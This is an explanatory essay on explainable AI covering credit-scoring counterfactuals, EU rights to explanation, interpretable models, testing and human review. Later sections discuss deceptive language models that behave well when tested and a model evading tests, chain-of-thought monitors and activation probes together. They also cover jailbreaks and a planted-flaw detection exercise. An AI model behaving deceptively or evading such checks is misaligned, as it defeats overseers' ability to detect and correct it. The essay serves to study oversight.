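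The lender can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed case, so it avoids the main weakness of attributions, whose sign may not match the effect of a change. But the applicant learns little from it about how the model works. "With an income of 50,000, we would have approved you" would also be true of a lender that approved everyone earning at least 50,000 and ignored everything else. An applicant who waited two years, still earning less than 50,000, would be approved by the first lender but not by the second.

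Counterfactuals are even less informative for images. The smallest change to an X-ray that alters a network's answer may adjust thousands of pixels too slightly for anyone to see. Wachter and colleagues discuss how such changes, called adversarial perturbations, relate to counterfactual explanations.

### Why the advice can fail

Suppose the applicant gets a raise to 50,000 and applies again a few months later. By then the lender has retrained its model, and the weight on income has fallen from 0.02 to 0.015. She now scores 0.75 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.75, less than before the raise, and the lender refuses her again. The other two counterfactuals no longer hold either. With her old income, five years in the job would now give her 0.8, and a clean payment record would give her 0.9.

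The first explanation was faithful, and she understood and acted on it. It failed only the last step of the test, because the change did not have the intended effect.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identify a stable model as one of several assumptions that people easily overlook. Their criticism also covers the "principal reasons" that US credit laws have long required lenders to give, since both kinds of explanation pick out a few features and leave out the rest. The loan example can illustrate their other assumptions:

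- The change corresponds to something a person can do. If the applicant reaches 50,000 by moving to a new employer, her years in the job fall to zero and her score becomes 1.0 + 0 − 0.3 = 0.7. Following the advice has made her score worse.
- The spread of the data is enough to compare changes in different features. Two more years in a job may be easy for one person and unbearable for another, whatever is typical among applicants.
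- The features matter only for this decision. A higher income might cost her a housing benefit.
- More of a good thing always helps. This is true of the formula, but a network could approve her at 50,000 and refuse her at 60,000.
- The decision has only two outcomes. If the lender also sets interest rates, she might reach 1.0 and get a loan she can't afford.

Barocas and colleagues also point to a paradox about autonomy. These explanations are supposed to respect a person's freedom to choose her own course. But to recommend a change she could realistically make, a lender would have to learn much more about her life, and would then be choosing for her. Several explanations are usually true at once, so a lender can also pick one that looks acceptable.

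Wachter and colleagues propose offering several counterfactuals, which answers part of this criticism because the applicant can choose the change that suits her. But this also makes the model harder to keep secret, a tension that Barocas and colleagues recognise. Someone who learns that either 10,000 more in income or two more years in the job would have been enough can work out that the lender treats each year in the job as equal to 5,000 in income. With enough answers like this, a competitor could copy the model.

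A lender could deal with retraining by promising to honour its advice for, say, twelve months. But if it reduced the weight on income because income turned out to be a weaker predictor of repayment, keeping the promise would mean lending to people it now considers too risky. Some lenders might accept that risk to treat people fairly, though they would have little reason to do so without outside pressure.

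The criticisms are much weaker when the applicant wants to contest the decision. Suppose the lender's records wrongly show missed payments. She can learn from the counterfactual "with no missed payments, you would have scored 1.1" that the error decided the case, and it doesn't matter what the model does next year. Similarly, a patient who learns that her pneumonia score would have been low without the word "PORTABLE" on the X-ray can't change how the hospital took that image, but she has a good reason to ask for another scan. Both the applicant and the patient still need someone to listen to them.

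### What a company has to explain

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some power to challenge automated decisions. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. This right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, she can still demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

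For years people disagreed about whether those words amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that they do. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by the company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

The company told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and argued that it could withhold the rest as trade secrets. According to the Viennese court that later heard the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good, but the company had actually assessed her as unable to pay €10 a month, which would make the explanation unfaithful.

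An expert appointed by the Viennese court said CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, ruled that a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The company must provide an explanation even if its system is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a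 counterfactual explanation.

Giving a counterfactual instead of the weights makes sense for a network with millions of weights, but less so for a simple formula. A loan applicant judged by a formula with three weights would be better off knowing those weights than any single counterfactual, because she could calculate the effect of every option herself.

The Court did not guarantee CK enough information to check the explanation herself. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. An authority with the real formula could discover that a company's explanation was not faithful to it, but the person who received the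 explanation probably could not.

### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

CK could rely on these rights because a machine had in effect made the decision. When a bank employee or a doctor decides after looking at a score, the decision is not based solely on automated processing, and Article 22 usually doesn't apply. The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, covers more of these cases, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

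Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as set out on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The text reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal adds that overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the danger of overreliance, and disregard, override or reverse the output. A refused applicant may benefit if the bank employee overseeing the system uses these powers, but she can't use them herself, and the employee may accept the system's output even when it is wrong.

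According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the person judged has the right to ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a system listed in Annex III, has legal or similarly significant effects, and affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right could help an applicant even when a bank employee had the final say.

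The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act excludes critical infrastructure systems and systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, such as a pneumonia network. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Shortly before the Act's adoption, a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questioned how much Article 86 adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, but concluded that the article could still be useful.

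The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems and most duties attached to them. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I.

The amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86. Before the amendment, Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), had given 2 August 2026 as the starting date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, confirms that this is still the date for provisions that were not postponed. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

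The amended Act's treatment of existing systems may matter more. If a high-risk system is already in use before the postponed rules start, the Act binds the companies that supply or use it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Under this wording, a private lender that introduces a scoring system in 2026 and leaves its design unchanged seems to owe no explanation under Article 86, even after 2027. An applicant would have to rely on the GDPR, which may not help if an employee made the decision.

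| Provision | What the person judged gets | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Information: how the system used her data to reach the result | Now |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human review: a person must intervene and hear her challenge, in contract and consent cases | Now |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Nothing directly: the overseer must be able to override the system | December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (Annex I) |
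| AI Act, Article 86 | Information: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally August 2026, but possibly not before December 2027 |

None of these provisions entitles her to a different decision. A human reviewer can consider her objection and refuse the loan again. The GDPR's rules may also change, since the law firm Freshfields reports that a separate package on data and cybersecurity is still under negotiation, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027.

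### Using the rights in practice

CK's experience suggests that enforcing a right to an explanation can take years. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain its assessment. The company went to court, which found in a final ruling in October 2019 that the company had broken the law. But the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, although it had given CK no further information. CK challenged that decision in the Viennese court, which sent its questions to the Court of Justice in 2022.

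The answers came in February 2025, more than five years after the final order. The case was still not over, because the Court of Justice of the European Union only interprets EU law. The national court has to decide the dispute itself, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The case was about getting an explanation, and getting the phone contract would have been a separate dispute.

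We can't infer from one case how often people succeed, and this one is probably unusual, since a request that a company answers promptly never reaches the Court of Justice. To measure success fairly, researchers would need to follow people through every stage, from asking for an explanation to getting a different decision. If, for instance, one refused applicant in ten asked for an explanation, half of those contested the decision and a fifth of the challenges succeeded, only one applicant in a hundred would get a different decision.

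BEUC, which represents more than 40 national consumer organisations, warns in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without clear guidelines Article 86 could become a "purely formal obligation". It recommends that companies explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and that a company that refuses to explain give its reasons within a short, fixed time. BEUC is an advocate and argues from the law rather than from data on how many people request explanations, but explaining by default would clearly help people who don't know they have the right to ask.

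BEUC also wants explanations to help people complain to the authorities that enforce the AI Act. An applicant who learned that a lender's system relied on faulty data could report it even if her own loan was no longer worth pursuing. If the authority then made the lender correct the system, her complaint would help applicants who had never asked for an explanation.

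## Does control need explanations at all?

Researchers disagree about how much control over a network depends on explanations. Some believe nobody can control a network without understanding how it works internally. Others would switch to simpler models, or test networks thoroughly and accept that nobody understands them. Critics of human review doubt that a person with an explanation controls much. Others take the more modest view that explanations are one weak safeguard among several.

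### Understanding the network from the inside

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei argues that nobody can reliably predict or rule out dangerous behaviour in a language model while its workings remain opaque. For example, developers discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, only when someone tries it. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all such prompts systematically.

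Amodei's argument is most persuasive about deceit. A model that had learned to deceive people might also behave well whenever people tested it, so good behaviour would prove little. He compares such tests to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. He hopes instead for something like a brain scan, in which researchers would look inside a model for a tendency to lie or seek power, try to correct it with further training, and then scan again. He expected a reliable scan within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was to detect most problems in models by 2027.

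Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of tools for looking inside the model. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that those teams needed the tools. A better test would give the same flawed models to some teams with the tools and some without. If the teams without the tools found just as many flaws, the case for looking inside models would be much weaker.

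A scan would also have to be nearly complete to rule anything out. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, researchers have found about 3% of the concepts at most. Finding a feature for deceit would be important, but if they didn't find one, it could still be among the other 97%. Amodei thinks it is too early for governments to require such scans, because it isn't clear what companies should have to do.

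### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would rather replace an opaque model than explain it, at least for decisions that can seriously harm someone. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, and the company keeps the formula secret. On data from one Florida county, Rudin reports similar error rates for a model with just three rules, which the computer applies in order:

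1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. A program found these rules by minimising

(share of people misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

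With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the errors by at least one percentage point.

A 40-year-old who learns that the third rule applied to him can check whether his record contains more than three offences. With COMPAS, he would have to check over 130 entries. If each entry has a 1% chance of a typing error, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99^130, or 73%. With the rule list's three inputs, the chance is 3%. A judge can also see what the rule list leaves out. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

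Readable rules can still be bad rules, and some people would object to predicting arrests from age and sex. Rudin, Chen and colleagues accept this in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). In their view, a readable model lets people decide whether or not to trust it.

In AIhub's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin says that three rules can match a complicated score because the data are noisy. Two defendants with identical records may behave differently for reasons that no record contains, so beyond a certain point a more complicated model predicts no better. Many different models then predict about equally well, and some of them are usually simple. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on one of her talks, describes a public competition to predict loan defaults in which her group's short scoring systems matched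 the opaque models.

Readable models can even end up more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But engineers who could read a model noticed mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

### Must an explanation be either wrong or unnecessary?

Rudin also has a general argument against explaining opaque models. If an explanation matched a network perfectly, people could use the explanation and throw away the network. An imperfect explanation is wrong somewhere, and even if it is right 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which 10% is wrong.

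The first half of this dilemma assumes that an explanation is a copy of the whole network, but many explanations describe much less. "With an income of 50,000, we would have approved you" can be exactly true of a lender's network, but the lender would still need the network to decide other applications. Rudin answers that incomplete explanations often leave out what matters. She shows a photograph of a husky with two heat maps, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so neither helps anyone understand why the network would choose one answer over the other.

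The second half is stronger than it looks from the 90% figure, because the mistakes may not be spread evenly. Suppose a network labels five defendants in every 100 as dangerous. A simplified model that never labels anyone as dangerous agrees with the network 95% of the time, but it disagrees on the five defendants who most need an explanation.

A simplified model can also match the original model's outputs while relying on different factors. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a formula can use race to approximate a score that was calculated without it.

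However, an explanation that is sometimes wrong is a problem mainly for people who can't check it. A developer who gets ten suspicions from heat maps, one of them false, can test all ten and waste only one experiment. A judge who acts on ten such explanations without testing them will decide one defendant's case on a false basis. Rudin comes close to conceding this when she writes that the pneumonia network's use of the word "PORTABLE" would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model". Her dilemma is therefore a good reason not to rely on an unchecked explanation when deciding about a person, but it gives little reason to stop using explanations to look for faults.

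Her alternative works best on tables of meaningful facts, such as income and age. For images, Rudin and colleagues say that readable networks need not sacrifice accuracy, but the concept bottleneck models described earlier still lose some. INFORMS reports that her team's simpler model for predicting breast cancer performed "nearly as well" as the opaque one. (It also showed that a difference between the left and right breast can be an early sign of cancer, which doctors had not known.)

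Rudin has no alternative yet for language models. She told AIhub that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because nobody knows what that would mean for them. A lender can follow her advice today, but a hospital that wants software to summarise patients' notes can't. The hospital might not have to, since Rudin and colleagues don't insist on interpretable models when a person can verify or correct the output afterwards. A doctor could compare a short summary with the notes, but the summary saves her little time if she has to reread them all.

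Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a completely opaque model. If skilled people repeatedly tried and failed to match an opaque model's accuracy with a readable one, that would be evidence against her view. She has proposed a rule that could produce such evidence by requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. Companies may resist the rule because a model simple enough to fit on an index card is hard to sell.

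### Reliability instead of reasons

Others think that people who want control should focus on testing. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, examines the demand that a medical AI system justify its advice by showing how it follows from the causes of disease and the principles of treatment. He points out that doctors often can't do this themselves. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it did. He argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, evidence that a method works can matter more than an explanation of why it works.

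*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion based on the weaknesses of the explanations. Ghassemi and her colleagues doubt that current methods can support decisions about individual patients, and recommend thorough testing inside and outside the hospital where a system was developed. They still see a use for explanations. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, people should use them to audit systems for flaws and biases. Explanations would then go to developers and auditors instead of radiologists.

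If the pneumonia network had done as well at ten new hospitals as at the two that supplied its training data, a radiologist would have had a good reason to use it even without knowing how it worked, and a better reason than any heat map could have given her.

But a test is informative only if its cases are well chosen. Rudin and colleagues mention a model for fertility treatment whose reported AUC was too high because the test included many obvious cases. Suppose a model ranks a good embryo above a difficult bad one 60% of the time, and above an obviously bad one every time. If half the bad embryos in the test are obvious, its AUC is (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8, although it is barely better than guessing in the difficult cases, where a doctor needs help.

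Rare failures are even harder to detect by testing. A network that makes a serious mistake in an average of 1 in 1,000 cases has a 5% chance of making none in 3,000 test cases (0.999^3000). This calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases, which may stop being true when the hospital buys a new scanner.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue against critics of explanation that clinical testing alone can't prevent a loss of control. Researchers could settle this by collecting cases in which a network passed demanding tests and later failed, and checking how often an explanation would have revealed the fault in advance. They would also have to count false alarms, since heat maps sometimes highlight a hospital tag that the network ignores.

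### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

Human decision-makers are opaque too. *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) argues that a machine that does a person's job should normally meet the same standard of explanation as the person. When a town council bans tall buildings, residents want to know its reasons. They don't ask for scans of the councillors' brains, even though scans would be closer to the physical causes of the vote. If the council says it wants to protect the parks and believes tall buildings would spoil them, residents can assess and challenge that reason.

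Zerilli would explain a network's decisions in the same way, by describing what it treats as true and what it is trying to do, though he doesn't claim that networks literally have beliefs. For a network that scores prisoners who apply for parole, the description might include the rule "a serious offence by someone over a certain age means high risk". The rule must predict the network's outputs much better than chance, and at least as accurately as officials' stated reasons predict their decisions, but it doesn't have to match the calculation inside the network. Zerilli thinks that if a network associated a prisoner's Hispanic heritage with crime, knowing this would be enough for the prisoner to challenge his score in court, even without knowing the network's weights.

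This answers Rudin directly, but her example of race and COMPAS shows the answer's main weakness. A rule can predict a score accurately even though the score doesn't use it, so the prisoner might go to court over a rule that played no part in the decision. To find out whether the network uses heritage, someone would have to change only the recorded heritage and run the network again.

One reason to hold machines to a higher standard than people is that we can investigate them more thoroughly with little effort, for example by rerunning a decision, which we can't do with a judge. Another is scale, because a lender's network may repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases, while different employees would make different mistakes. However, if regulators demand more from a network than any official could provide, the decision may be left to an official who could be less accurate and no easier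 to understand.

Zerilli treats equal standards as a presumption that other considerations can outweigh. He also assumes that the networks he discusses, which learn to predict labels, are too simple to have hidden motives. That assumption is reasonable for credit scoring but much less safe for the language models Amodei worries about, because the reasons they give could be part of a deception.

### Reviewers who control nothing

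Some critics think adding a human reviewer mainly makes a system look safe. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to machines that people operate from a distance. The operator receives sensor readings and sends back commands, which forms a loop. Most decision software has no such return path. A bank employee receives a score, and perhaps an explanation, but nothing she does goes back to the model, so she is "in the loop" only in the sense of being kept informed.

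Wilson and colleagues call the misleading use of the phrase "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They cite Ben Green's argument that requirements for human oversight let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the resulting harm. Adding a nominal reviewer can also put a decision outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

Explanations can add to the false impression. Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, warn against requiring after-the-fact explanations of opaque medical software. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they call what doctors gain from such explanations "ersatz understanding", because the doctors only think they understand the system better. Suppose a bank makes its employee confirm that she has read the explanation for every score. If a decision turns out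 to be unlawful, the bank has a record that she made an informed choice, even if she had 30 seconds per case and an approval target. She could then take the blame for a system she had no power to change, which is the illusion of control that Gaube and colleagues describe.

The number of times a company's reviewers overrule its system is weak evidence of control. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong, and a reviewer reverses 20 of its answers. If she picks them at random, about two reversals will correct a mistake and 18 will create one, so the errors rise to about 116. If 15 of her reversals correct a mistake and five create one, the errors fall to 90.

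These objections apply to bad review, and a hospital could still give its reviewers enough time, information and authority to do the job properly. Wilson and colleagues don't want to abolish human review. They propose observing reviewers at work to see how often they override the machine and what happens when they do. If most reviewers corrected many more mistakes than they created, the charge of humanwashing would be hard to sustain.

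### Evidence for and against each option

Tim Miller, a computer scientist who studies explanation, proposed in 2023 that software help people weigh the possible answers by showing the evidence for and against each one, instead of recommending one answer and justifying it.

With an ordinary system, a radiologist might read, "Pneumonia, because of the cloudy patch in the left lung." With Miller's, she might begin with two possibilities of her own, pneumonia and heart failure. The software would point to the cloudy patch as evidence for pneumonia and the absence of fever in the patient's notes as evidence against it. It would point to an enlarged heart as evidence for heart failure. She would then make the diagnosis herself, without first having to accept or reject the software's diagnosis.

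This could reduce overreliance. In the experiment with moles, GPT-4V would have had to give the evidence that an unusual mole was harmless as well as argue for the classifier's diagnosis. The radiologist could check much of the evidence against the X-ray and the notes, so it would matter less whether the software described the network's calculation faithfully.

The approach would probably take longer, though, and if a language model wrote both sides, it could argue badly for each. Showing more options doesn't seem to be enough, since radiologists who saw GPT-4's list of five diagnoses often adopted a wrong one from the top. A fair trial would compare Miller's approach with a plain recommendation. The approach would have failed if people kept fewer of the AI's right answers and rejected no more of its wrong ones.

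### Several weak safeguards

Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that such research will not reliably detect a deceptive model. Testing a model from the outside is also unreliable, so he recommends using both, along with other safeguards, in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

The benefit of combining safeguards depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of getting past each of three checks: a set of tests, a monitor that reads its chain of thought, and a probe that reads its activations. If the checks are independent, its chance of getting past all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But a model that recognises a test might also keep its written reasoning harmless, so the first two checks could fail together. If they always do, the chance rises to 0.2², or 4%. If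 all three always fail together, it is 20%, the same as with one check.

Inspecting a model's internals is valuable on this view because deceptive behaviour may not evade this check in the same way as it evades others. Researchers could measure this by planting flaws in models and recording which checks detect each one. The argument would be much weaker if the probe almost never caught a flaw that the other checks had missed. Weak safeguards can also do harm if they make people careless. A company may take more risks with three checks than with one, and critics of humanwashing would expect it to advertise all three.

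### Where the disagreement lies

The disagreement is partly about whether a partly faithful explanation is useful, which depends on where its mistakes fall. If they are random, an auditor who reads a thousand explanations can still get a fair picture of what a network usually does, but she may be misled if they are concentrated in unusual cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of the disguised request for password-searching software was such a case, since the attribution graph broke down at the scrambled words. Such gaps are acceptable in Nanda's approach if another safeguard covers them, but not in a single scan meant to rule out deceit.

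People also disagree about whether testing can cover situations that nobody has foreseen. It can for Rudin's three rules. With 80 possible ages, two sexes and up to 19 prior offences, there are 80 × 2 × 20 = 3,200 possible inputs, and a computer could list the prediction for each in less than a second. A hospital can't list every possible X-ray, but it can collect a large sample of the ones it is likely to see. The users of a language model can type anything, including text designed to defeat its safeguards, so no sample stays representative for long. London's argument is therefore most convincing for narrow medical systems, and Amodei's for general language models.

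A company that sells a model can escape the consequences of its mistakes. During the 2018 California wildfires, a commercial model from BreezoMeter rated the air as good while ash was falling on people's cars. Rudin points out that nobody outside the company could find out why, and that a free government index would have been reliable. The people who breathed the smoke suffered the consequences. Similarly, a prisoner may serve extra years because of a typing error in a risk score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing.

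If the companies had to pay for such errors, they would have a reason to find out whether readable rules, more tests or better explanations prevented the most harm. As long as they don't have to pay, the people they judge need more than an average error rate. A lender may know from testing that 2% of its refusals are mistakes, but this doesn't tell an applicant whether hers is one of them. To find out, she needs to know which facts the lender used and whether they were correct.
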